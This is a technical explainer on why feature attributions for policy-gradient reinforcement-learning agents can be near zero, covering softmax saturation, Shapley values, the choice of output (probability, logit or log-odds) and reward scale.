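# Near-Zero Attributions for the Actions of Policy-Gradient Agents: Finding the Cause

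## How policy-gradient agents choose actions and how attribution methods score them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Most current agents are neural networks, and people can't tell from reading the weights why an agent steered left rather than right. One way to explain such a choice is feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one of the agent's outputs, usually with a separate set of scores for each available action.

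An action's feature attributions are near-zero when they are all negligible compared with those for other actions or agents. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents with three algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner and computed attributions for each. The A2C agent's attributions were negligible in both games. The meaning of near-zero attributions depends on how the agent turns features into an action and how the explainer (the attribution method and its settings) turns the agent's outputs into scores.

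### States, returns and Q-values

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment answers with a reward $r$ and a new state. A state is a list of features, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out. For a simulated moon lander these might be altitude and vertical velocity. For the Atari agents of Qian and colleagues they are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

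$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting. It either names one action for each state or gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Two further quantities measure how well a policy does: the state value $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$, and the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ there and following the policy afterwards.

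*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns Q-values and has no separate policy. Its network maps the state to one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value. During training, the agent sometimes takes a random action instead, to keep exploring. It stores its experience in a memory, samples past steps from it at random, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$.

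Q-values are in units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles the correct Q-values but doesn't change the ranking of the actions. Scores differ greatly between Atari games, so Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 during training. This let them use one learning rate for all the games, but it also removed the difference between large and small rewards.

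### Learning action probabilities

REINFORCE, A2C and PPO are policy-gradient algorithms: they adjust the action probabilities directly. The network's last layer gives each action an unnormalised score, the logit $z_a$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Qian and colleagues give an example from Ms. Pac-Man, using a simple model they fitted to imitate their PPO agent. Four actions have logits of 3.84, 4.89, −12.02 and 3.29, and the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.23, 0.65, 0.00 and 0.13. Before rounding, the third probability is about 3 in 100 million. If a feature raised that action's logit by 2, the probability would grow sevenfold and still round to zero, so the feature's score depends heavily on whether the attribution method explains the probability or the logit.

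Training needs a rule for moving the network's weights $\theta$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of the policy gradient. For a batch of $N$ recorded steps it is

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more probable. The multiplier $\hat{A}_t$ estimates the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average from the same state. The algorithm averages the product of the two over the batch and moves the weights along the result. Actions that did better than average become more probable, and the others become less probable.

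For a softmax policy, the derivative of $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is $1 - \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ with respect to the logit of the action taken, and $-\pi(b \mid s_t)$ with respect to the logit of any other action $b$. When the policy takes an action with probability 0.999, the derivative with respect to that action's logit is only 0.001. Because the other actions also rarely appear in the data, training does little to move the policy away from that action, even if it is a poor one.

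REINFORCE, the oldest of the three algorithms, uses the plain return $R_t$ in place of the advantage. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. When all rewards are positive, for instance, every action taken is pushed towards higher probability, with better actions just pushed harder. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) describes the usual remedy of subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state. This reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. REINFORCE also discards each batch of experience after a single update, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) notes.

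A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, learns the baseline. The actor is the part that outputs action probabilities, and the critic is the part that estimates $V(s)$. In practice the two often share every layer of the network except the last. After $k$ steps the algorithm estimates the advantage as

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

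Suppose the critic estimates the value of the current state as 5 and the next state as 6, and the agent collects a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the advantage is $1 + 5.4 - 5 = 1.4$. Because this is positive, the update makes the action more probable. Several copies of the agent collect experience in parallel, and A2C averages their gradients into one update. In A3C, the earlier version, each copy updates the weights without waiting for the others. After training, the critic is not used to choose actions.

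Both A2C and PPO usually add an entropy bonus, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, to the training objective. The entropy of a policy in a given state, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. For the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man, the maximum is about 2.2. In the 2016 experiments, the bonus improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too early on a single inferior action.

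PPO, or proximal policy optimization, makes several passes over each batch instead of one. To keep those passes from carrying the policy too far, it tracks the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ between the new and the old probability of each action taken, and maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

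with $\epsilon$ at 0.2, say. If an action with a positive advantage had probability 0.50 when the agent collected the batch, raising it to 0.60 improves the objective and raising it further gains nothing. The full PPO objective also includes the critic's squared error and an entropy bonus, but Schulman and colleagues left the bonus out of their tests on simulated robots. The name of an algorithm, then, does not tell a reader whether anything in training held the probabilities apart from 0 and 1.

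### From outputs to scores

The best-known attribution methods rest on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the features. The payoff $v(C)$ is the explained output, for example the probability of one action, when only the features in the set $C$ are known. With $F$ as the set of all $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

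$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The attribution to feature $i$ is the change in the output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example with two features. A self-driving car turns right at a junction where a sign shows a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). Agent A uses only the direction, while Agent B can decide from either feature. Each agent chooses at random when it lacks the information it needs.

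| Features known | Agent A: probability of turning right | Agent B: probability of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For Agent A, the direction adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 0.5 and the distance's is 0. For Agent B, the direction adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The distance also gets 0.25, by the same reasoning. The scores for turning left are the same with the signs reversed.

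Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the output with all features known minus the output with none known (0.5 for both agents above). Linearity means that if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores, so multiplying an output by 100 multiplies every score by 100. Nullity gives a score of zero to any feature that never changes the output, whatever else is known. Symmetry gives equal scores to features that contribute equally.

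Each bracket in the formula is a difference between two averages of the output, so no score can be larger than the gap between the output's highest and lowest values. If an action's probability never rises above 0.001, none of its scores can exceed 0.001, even if one feature multiplies that probability by fifty. If the probability is 0.9 in every state, all the scores are exactly zero.

The converse of nullity does not hold, however, because a feature can score zero and still affect the action. For example, an action might depend on two independent features, each on half the time, and have probability 0.5 when both are on, 0.75 when exactly one is, and 0 when neither is. In the state with both on, revealing either feature first raises the expected probability from 0.5 to 0.625, and revealing the other lowers it back to 0.5. Each feature therefore contributes +0.125 when revealed first and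 −0.125 when revealed second, which average to a score of zero.

Computing Shapley values exactly is rarely practical, since even 16 features have 65,536 subsets. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate them. One method picks a random order of the features and a random state from the background data, a sample of states whose values stand in for absent features. It computes the output using the true values of the features that precede $i$ and the background state's values for the rest. It then sets feature $i$ to its true value and records the change in the output. The estimate is the mean of many such changes. KernelSHAP evaluates the output for a range of feature subsets, then solves a weighted least-squares problem to score all features at once. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that the SHAP software treats features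 as independent, so it may query the agent on combinations of values that never occur together.

Integrated gradients works from slopes. The user chooses a baseline input $x'$, such as a blank screen, and the method moves in a straight line from there to the actual input $x$. Along the way it accumulates the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to each feature, and it multiplies the total by the distance that the feature travelled:

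$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. If an action's probability is tiny at both ends of the line, this sum is close to zero. If the probability stays tiny along the whole line, the slopes are small too, because the softmax is nearly flat there. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists the method among those that can identify the most important features of an agent's observation.

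Perturbation saliency is the simplest of these methods. It alters one part of the input, for example by blurring a patch of the screen, and scores that part by how much the output changes. Greydanus and colleagues applied it to Atari agents in 2018. The method can miss the influence of redundant features. Agent B still turns right when either the direction or the distance is hidden, because the other is enough. Each feature therefore scores zero, whereas the Shapley values are 0.25 each.

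All these methods divide one output for one state among the features of that state. Crediting a return to past actions is a different task, such as determining which moves led to a win. The advantage estimate used in training does this roughly. Some explanation methods also address this task, and Cheng and colleagues call them state-level methods to distinguish them from feature-level ones. A move can be decisive for the return and still have near-zero attributions if the agent would have made it in any state.

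### Three candidate causes

An attribution may be near zero because the policy ignores the features, which is how Qian and colleagues explain the results for their A2C agents. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and their Road Runner agent also took a single action in all 278,159 of its states. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the recordings come from deterministic play, in which the agent always takes its most probable action. An agent whose most probable action is the same in every state, with probability 0.5 in some and 0.95 in others, would produce the same recorded actions even though its probabilities depend on the features.

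A2C by itself does not produce the result either. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, had earlier trained A2C on the same two games. In both, they found influential features and agents that used more than one action. In *ReShap* itself, the A2C agent for a moon-landing task responded most to vertical velocity.

Another possible cause of near-zero attributions is the reward scale, meaning the size of the rewards used in training after any multiplication or clipping. Rescaling rewards after training does not change the attributions, because a trained actor computes its action probabilities from the state alone. During training, however, the effect could be large. If all rewards are multiplied by $c$ and the critic is accurate, the advantages are also multiplied by $c$, but the entropy bonus is unchanged. When $c$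 is very small, the bonus dominates and keeps the actions almost equally probable in every state. When $c$ is very large, a few early updates can push one action's probability close to one and the rest close to zero, where small softmax gradients make recovery difficult. In both cases, the probabilities barely vary with the state.

That argument is theoretical, and optimisers that rescale gradients will weaken it. The published measurements concern performance, not attributions. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that A2C averaged 0.99 over 12 runs on the small test game Catch at a reward scale of 1, but only 0.008 at a scale of 0.001 and 0.002 at a scale of 1,000. PPO is also sensitive to reward scale. In a simulated trading game, *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) found that multiplying the reward by 100 lowered PPO's payoff in every run. Qian and colleagues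 trained all three algorithms in their Atari experiments on rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1. Reward scale alone therefore cannot explain why their A2C agents differ from the others, though a scale that suits one algorithm's settings may not suit another's.

The remaining possible cause is that the policy does depend on the features but the attribution method fails to detect it, as perturbation saliency does with Agent B. Attributions can also be near zero because they were computed for the wrong output. Beechey and colleagues (2023) computed Shapley values for the state value of an optimal noughts-and-crosses player facing an equally good opponent. Two of the opponent's marks forced the player to block, yet every square scored exactly zero, because such games always end in a draw and the predicted return never changes. They also show that attributions for a value can be non-zero when the best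 action never changes. In a small grid world where the best action is north in every state, the Q-value of going north has non-zero attributions because the agent's position affects how much return is left to collect. A DQN agent that always took the same action could therefore have sizeable attributions for its Q-values, while an A2C agent with identical behaviour had none for its action probabilities.

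These causes can occur together. A badly chosen reward scale may make a policy ignore its features, in which case the first two candidates are the result and the origin of the same failure. Even then, the policy may depend weakly on its features, and an explainer that works with probabilities near 0 or 1 can easily hide this dependence.

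## Choosing which output of the agent to explain

Attribution methods explain one number at a time, and a policy-gradient agent produces several for the same decision: an action's probability, its logit, a comparison between two actions, or the critic's estimate of the return. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the logit as the standard output for models that choose among several classes, while Beechey and colleagues explain an agent's behaviour through action probabilities. The same feature in the same state can have a negligible score for one output and a large score for another, so the choice of output can determine whether the feature appears to matter.

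### Limits on an action's scores

When the explained output is an action's probability, the payoff with all features known is $\pi(a \mid s)$. With no features known, it is the action's average probability $\bar\pi(a)$ over the background data. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference:

$$\sum_{i \in F} \phi_i(a,s) = \pi(a \mid s) - \bar\pi(a)$$

If a self-driving car brakes with probability 0.97 in the current state and 0.95 on average, its features' attribution scores add up to only 0.02, even though the car is almost certain to brake. This is because the scores account only for the difference between the two probabilities.

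Large scores can also cancel and leave a small total. For example, a lander might fire its engine with probability 0.5, plus 0.4 if it is falling fast and minus 0.4 if it is tilted. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, the average probability is 0.5. When the lander is both falling fast and tilted, the probability is again 0.5, so the scores add up to zero, with +0.2 for falling fast and −0.2 for the tilt.

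The range of the probability gives a firmer limit, because no single score can exceed it. If $m$ and $M$ are the action's lowest and highest probabilities over all the inputs that the explainer evaluates, then

$$|\phi_i(a,s)| \le M - m$$

If the output has a wide range but the scores are near zero, the scores need another explanation, such as cancellation within the state or a fault in the estimate. The range needs to be measured over every input the explainer uses. Recorded states may not be enough, because SHAP also evaluates artificial inputs that combine features from different states.

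Averaging signed scores over states can itself produce zeros. Beechey and colleagues proved that a feature's signed scores for an action's probability average exactly zero over the states the agent visits, whatever the policy. Each score measures a departure from an average over those same states, so the positive and negative scores cancel out. Their proof assumes that the explainer fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones. Qian and colleagues plotted mean absolute scores, which avoid this problem.

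### Why very likely and very unlikely actions get small scores

The softmax makes the range narrow for some actions even when their logits vary a good deal. The logarithm of an action's probability is its logit minus $\log \sum_b e^{z_b}$. Differentiating with respect to a feature $x$ and multiplying by the probability gives

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial x} = \pi(a \mid s)\left[\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x} - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x}\right]$$

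Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same expression for image classifiers, which also end in a softmax. The bracket is the slope of the action's own logit minus the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits, and it is multiplied by the action's probability. If an action has probability 0.002, a feature that raises its logit at a rate of 1 relative to that average raises its probability at a rate of only 0.002.

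An almost certain action has small slopes too. Its own logit gets nearly all the weight in the average, so the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel. Regrouping the terms shows that the slope is at most $\pi(a \mid s)\,(1 - \pi(a \mid s))$ times the largest gap between the slope of this action's logit and the slope of any other action's logit. The product $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 for a probability of 0.5 but about 0.001 for a probability of 0.001 or 0.999.

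The slopes for all the actions add up to zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. The same holds for Shapley values. By linearity, a feature's scores summed over all actions equal its score for the total probability, which never changes:

$$\sum_a \phi_i(a,s) = 0$$

Each feature's scores sum to zero across the actions, so when there are only a few actions, a feature cannot have a large score for exactly one of them and negligible scores for the rest.

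A small example shows how much the choice of output matters. An agent has three actions, A, B and C, with logits 6, $2x$ and 0. Its only feature, $x$, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and is 1 in the current state. Because $x$ is the only feature, its Shapley value is the output at $x = 1$ minus the average of the outputs at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability when $x = 0$ | 0.9951 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
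| Probability when $x = 1$ | 0.9796 | 0.0179 | 0.0024 |
| Attribution to $x$ for the probability | −0.0077 | 0.0077 | −0.00002 |
| Attribution to $x$ for the logit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When $x$ changes from 0 to 1, B becomes seven times as probable, yet its probability attribution is only about 0.008. Its logit attribution is 1. C's logit attribution is exactly 0 because $x$ does not enter its logit, and its probability attribution is nonzero only because B's probability rises. Someone looking only at the probability attributions would call both scores near-zero, although $x$ affects B's logit strongly and C's not at all.

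The same change in a logit affects an action's probability much more when the actions are about equally likely. If two actions have logits $2x - 1$ and 0, the first action's probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and $x$ scores 0.23, which is 30 times B's score. A feature can therefore change two agents' logits by the same amount and have very different attributions, just because one agent favors an action more strongly.

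The score of 0.008 is still a correct attribution for the probability of B. The agent rarely takes B whatever $x$ is, so someone who only wants to forecast its next action can ignore the feature. But it would be wrong to conclude from this score that the network does not respond to $x$.

Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as another output to explain. Its slope is the probability's slope divided by the probability, which removes the small factor in front of the bracket. In the example, B's attribution becomes 0.99. In their own trials on images, they found few visible differences between explaining probabilities and explaining their logarithms with Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from slopes at a single input. This is expected, because dividing all the slopes by the same number doesn't change the heatmap's pattern. With near-zero attributions, however, the problem is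 the size of the scores.

### Logits, centred logits and log-odds

Explaining raw logits has a serious drawback: different logits can describe the same policy. Adding any amount $t(s)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_a + t(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b + t(s)}} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, even if that amount depends on the state. Subtracting $2x$ from all three logits in the example gives $6 - 2x$, 0 and $-2x$. B's logit attribution then falls from 1 to 0, while A's and C's go from 0 to −1. Explaining raw logits can therefore create a near-zero attribution as well as remove one.

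Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the problem on VGG19, a standard image classifier, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They added 10 times the activity of the units for the top left corner of the image to every logit. This left the classifier's probabilities unchanged but moved the Grad-CAM heatmaps for the logits to the top left corner, whether the target was a football or a maze drawn on grass. The heatmaps for the probabilities did not change.

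This can happen without anyone tampering with the network. The classifier's training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so training does not correct a shift shared by all the logits. The same is true of the actor's objectives in REINFORCE, A2C and PPO, so two training runs could end with identical policies and quite different logit attributions.

Two simple changes remove the ambiguity. A centred logit is the action's logit minus the average logit of all $K$ actions:

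$$\tilde z_a = z_a - \frac{1}{K}\sum_b z_b$$

The log-odds of action $a$ against action $b$ are the difference between their logits:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = z_a - z_b$$

A shift shared by all the logits cancels in both the centred logits and the log-odds. In the example, the centred-logit attributions to $x$ are −1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and −1/3 for C, whether or not $2x$ is subtracted. For log-odds, the attribution to $x$ is 1 for B against either A or C, and 0 for A against C.

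Log-odds are easier to interpret than centred logits because they involve only two actions. C's centred logit has an attribution of −1/3 even though $x$ does not affect the odds of C against A. The attribution is negative only because B's logit raises the average. Centred logits can also hide an effect. If three actions have logits $x$, $2x$ and 0, the first action's centred logit is always zero, although a larger $x$ makes that action less likely relative to the second and more likely relative to the third.

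Centred logits nevertheless have a good theoretical basis. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) argues that explaining each class probability separately discards the ratios between them. The paper instead gives each feature a single "Shapley composition", which describes how that feature shifts the whole distribution. It proves that this is the only attribution satisfying linearity, symmetry and efficiency when probabilities combine by multiplication and rescaling. Taking the logarithms of a Shapley composition's components and subtracting their average gives the feature's Shapley values for the centred logits.

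One of their examples shows why looking at a single class can be misleading. A classifier assigned an iris flower to one of three species. Petal length had the second-largest overall effect of the four features, at 1.02 against 1.27 for petal width, but its effect in the direction of one species, *virginica*, was only about 0.01. A user who looked only at *virginica* would have dismissed one of the two most influential features.

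When features are missing, the calculation must average the log-odds themselves, as Noé and colleagues do. Averaging the probabilities and then taking log-odds gives a different result. In the three-action example, it reduces the score for B against C from 1 to 0.57.

Log-odds can also make a trivial effect look important, which is the opposite of the weakness that probabilities have. A feature that raised the logit of the very improbable Ms. Pac-Man action by 2 would raise its log-odds by the same amount, but no one watching the agent would notice. Readers therefore need to see the probabilities to interpret a large log-odds score. If the environment forbids an action, so that its probability is exactly zero, its log-odds are undefined.

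Research on classifiers does not settle which output works best in general. Lerma and Lucas mostly favour probabilities, but they suggest logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients vanish when the softmax is nearly flat. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the reverse, with methods of the Grad-CAM family doing better on probabilities and methods that integrate gradients along a path doing better on logits. Neither recommendation can be safely applied to reinforcement learning, and the algebra above is a better guide for near-zero attributions.

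### Action numbers and continuous actions

Some studies explain the number that the software assigns to the agent's selected action. This is a poor choice for discrete actions, because the numbering is arbitrary. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and the agent always takes the action with the same number. The average action number is 1. When the feature is 1, the agent takes action 1, so the attribution is $1 - 1 = 0$, even though the feature completely determines the action. Swapping the labels of actions 1 and 2 changes this attribution to 1 without changing the agent. Explaining the probability of the selected action instead gives an attribution of $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$ under either numbering.

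Beechey and colleagues (2023) reject this output for discrete actions because adding up actions has no meaning; the average of "left" and "fire", for example, is not an action. Qian and colleagues' experiments with simplified copies of their agents illustrate the problem. In Road Runner, which has 18 actions, copies that used linear regression to predict an action number and then rounded it earned almost none of the original agents' return. Copies that gave each action its own logit earned 90.5% of the DQN agent's return and 107% of the PPO agent's. These figures measure how well the copies played, not the quality of any attributions, but a Shapley calculation would use the same arbitrary action numbers.

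How to interpret the A2C scores also depends on which output they explain. Qian and colleagues define one payoff for the selected action and another for its probability, and their method can use either. If the scores explain the selected action, an agent that took the same action throughout its recorded play would get near-zero scores however much its probabilities varied, unless the explainer's artificial inputs triggered a different action. Near-zero scores for the probability would be stronger evidence that the policy doesn't depend on its features.

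A continuous action, such as the torque on a robot's joint, is a real quantity, so averaging it makes sense. Beechey and colleagues consider policies that draw the action from a bell curve of fixed width, and they explain the curve's mean. If the network also controls the width, a feature could change how much the actions vary without changing their mean.

Physical limits cause another kind of near-zero attribution. Suppose a motor accepts torques between −1 and 1, and the network outputs $3 + 2x$, with $x$ again equally likely to be 0 or 1. The software reduces both possible values to 1. At $x = 1$, the attribution is 1 for the network's output and 0 for the applied torque. Many agents use the smooth function tanh instead of a sharp cut-off, but the attribution for the applied torque is still only 0.002. The applied torque is the right output for explaining the robot's movement, but the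 network's output is the right one for checking whether the network responds to the feature.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

All the outputs so far describe how the agent acts. A person might instead want to know which features help it succeed, or which ones inform its estimate of future reward. Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning, and build it around three targets:

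- **Behaviour** is the probability of an action. When some features are missing, SVERL averages this probability over the states that match the known features.
- **Outcomes** are the returns the agent actually obtains. SVERL withholds features from the agent in the state under study, lets it act on what remains, and calculates the expected return. In all other states the agent sees everything.
- **Predictions** are estimates of the return, such as the critic's. SVERL averages the estimate over the states that match the known features, and the agent's actions stay the same.

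The self-driving car with the road signs shows how the targets differ. Each turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, the sign reads "right, 10 miles", but both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, the sign reads "left, 2 miles", and a wrong turn ends the journey. Like Agent B, the car can work out its usual turn from either feature, so the two have equal scores:

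| Score of each feature | Behaviour: the turn taken | Outcome: return obtained | Prediction: return estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign influences the turn but not the return, which is 8 either way. At the second, a car that can read either feature gets 9. A car that can read neither has to guess, so it gets 9 half the time and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 4. The two features share the difference of 5. The agent's predicted returns are 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second, with an average of 8.5. Each feature reveals where the car is, so each scores −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second.

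Explaining a value estimate does not explain behaviour, because hiding a feature from the critic changes its estimate of the remaining return but does not change the agent's actions in the calculation. In the grid world where north is always best, the return from the four non-final squares is 8, 8, 9 and 9. An agent on one of the lower-valued squares has a score of −0.5 for its vertical position, because knowing that position lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. Hiding the position would not change the agent's move or its actual return.

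It is just as easy to make the opposite error of treating a near-zero attribution for the critic as evidence that the actor ignores the feature. In the noughts-and-crosses position where every square scores zero for the predicted return, the outcome scores are largest for the opponent's two marks, because without seeing them the agent might fail to block and lose.

A feature's scores for different targets can have opposite signs. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of Mastermind, a game of guessing a secret code from clues. After one guess, a clue narrowed the possibilities to two codes. The clue had a large positive score for the agent's next guess and for the return obtained. But it had a large negative score for the predicted return, because another clue could have left only one possible code.

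Outcome scores take the most computation. Each combination of a state and a set of known features defines a slightly different policy, and computing the scores requires estimating the return of each one. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces these separate calculations with one neural network that takes the state and the feature set as inputs. Outcome scores also share a limitation with the first junction, which is that they are zero whenever the available actions are equally good, however strongly a feature influences the choice.

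### Explaining one action against another

People often want to know why an agent did one thing *rather than another*. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, propose counterfactual Shapley values for this purpose. The explained output is the difference between the Q-values of the best action $a^*$ and an alternative $a$. For a set $C$ of known features, the payoff is

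$$v(C) = Q_C(s_C, a^*) - Q_C(s_C, a)$$

where $s_C$ contains only the known features and $Q_C$ comes from an agent trained on those features alone. Exchanging the two actions reverses the sign of every score. Another version compares the best action with the average over all actions, and a third compares the values of the states to which the two actions lead.

Taking a difference removes whatever the two actions have in common. Shi and colleagues tested the third version on a three-by-three grid where moving right is always best. In one corner, the ordinary scores for the vertical and horizontal coordinates were 3.2 and 7.8 for the best action, and 3.2 and 5.8 for the next-best. The differences are 0 and 2, so only the horizontal coordinate favours moving right. The shared 3.2 measures how good the position is under either action.

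Training a new agent for every set of features soon becomes impractical. It also changes what is being explained. As Beechey and colleagues argue, an agent that learned without a feature may behave quite differently from the original agent when that feature is hidden. The results then describe how useful the features are for learning the task, not necessarily how the trained agent uses them.

The version based on state values also leaves out the reward for the action itself, which a Q-value includes. This may explain a negative total in a taxi simulation. The taxi had arrived with its passenger, so the best action was to let the passenger out. When this action was compared with a worse one, the four features' scores were −3.9, −1.9, −0.3 and 0.2, which add up to −5.9. If the scores explained the difference in Q-values, their total should be positive, because the best action has the higher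 Q-value.

For a policy-gradient agent, log-odds offer a similar comparison without retraining. In the three-action example, the log-odds of A against B fall from 6 to 4 when $x$ changes from 0 to 1. The odds drop from about 400:1 to about 55:1, and $x$ gets a score of −1. The policy still strongly prefers A, but $x$ has weakened that preference. However, log-odds measure how strongly the policy prefers one action, while Q-value differences measure how much return depends on the choice. Comparing a DQN agent with an A2C agent therefore requires a common scale.

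### Matching the output to the question

The right output depends on what the user wants to know, and each one has its own way of producing a misleading near-zero attribution:

| Question | Output to explain | When a near-zero attribution misleads |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the agent more likely to take this action? | The action's probability | The agent almost always or almost never takes the action |
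| Does the policy's preference between two actions depend on a feature? | Their log-odds | The feature affects a different pair of actions |
| What moves an action relative to all the others? | Its centred logit | The action's logit moves in step with the average |
| What determines a continuous action? | The applied action, or the requested one before any limit | The applied action stays at its limit |
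| Which features does the agent need in order to do well? | The return obtained with features withheld | Different actions lead to the same return |
| Which features help to estimate the return? | The critic's state value | The return is the same in every state, but the actions are not |
| How much return depends on choosing one action over another? | The difference between their Q-values | The two actions are equally good |

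For a near-zero probability attribution, the algebra suggests a first test that takes little compute, although no published experiment has established how well it works on trained agents. The test is to recompute the scores for the log-odds of the action against the most probable alternative, with the same agent, states and background data, and to record the range of the log-odds over every input the explainer evaluates. If the scores become substantial, the policy does respond to the features, but the softmax made the effect on the probability negligible. If the range of the log-odds is close to zero for every pair of actions, the policy is almost constant on those inputs, and the cause must be how the agent was trained or which inputs the explainer used. If the range is wide but the scores are still negligible, this suggests cancellation or a problem with the explainer.

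## Testing whether the reward scale is responsible

If the log-odds barely vary for any pair of actions, something in training left the policy almost constant, and the reward scale is one possible cause. Changing the scale changes the units of every value estimate, which rescales the attributions for critics and Q-values even when behaviour stays the same. It can also change what the actor learns, and only this second effect can make a policy insensitive to its features.

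### Attributions in units of reward

Multiplying every reward in an environment by a positive constant $c$ also multiplies a fixed policy's state values and Q-values by $c$. Beechey and colleagues adopt the linearity axiom for all their attributions, so each feature's score for these outputs is multiplied by $c$ too. In the grid world where north is always best, the agent's vertical position had a score of −0.5 for the predicted return. With an accurate critic, that score would be −50 if rewards were 100 times as large and −0.005 if they were one hundredth as large, but the agent would go north in all three cases.

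A near-zero attribution for a critic or a DQN agent may therefore simply reflect small rewards. If two agents differ only by a known multiplier, dividing it out puts their attribution scores on the same scale.

Some agents have value networks whose outputs are not in units of reward. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced Pop-Art, which normalises the network's training targets. The network outputs a normalised value $n(s)$, and the value in units of reward is $V(s) = \sigma\, n(s) + \mu$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ track the mean and standard deviation of the targets. Attributions for $V$ are $\sigma$ times those for $n$. With $\sigma = 500$, an attribution of 0.01 for $n$ corresponds to 5 points of return.

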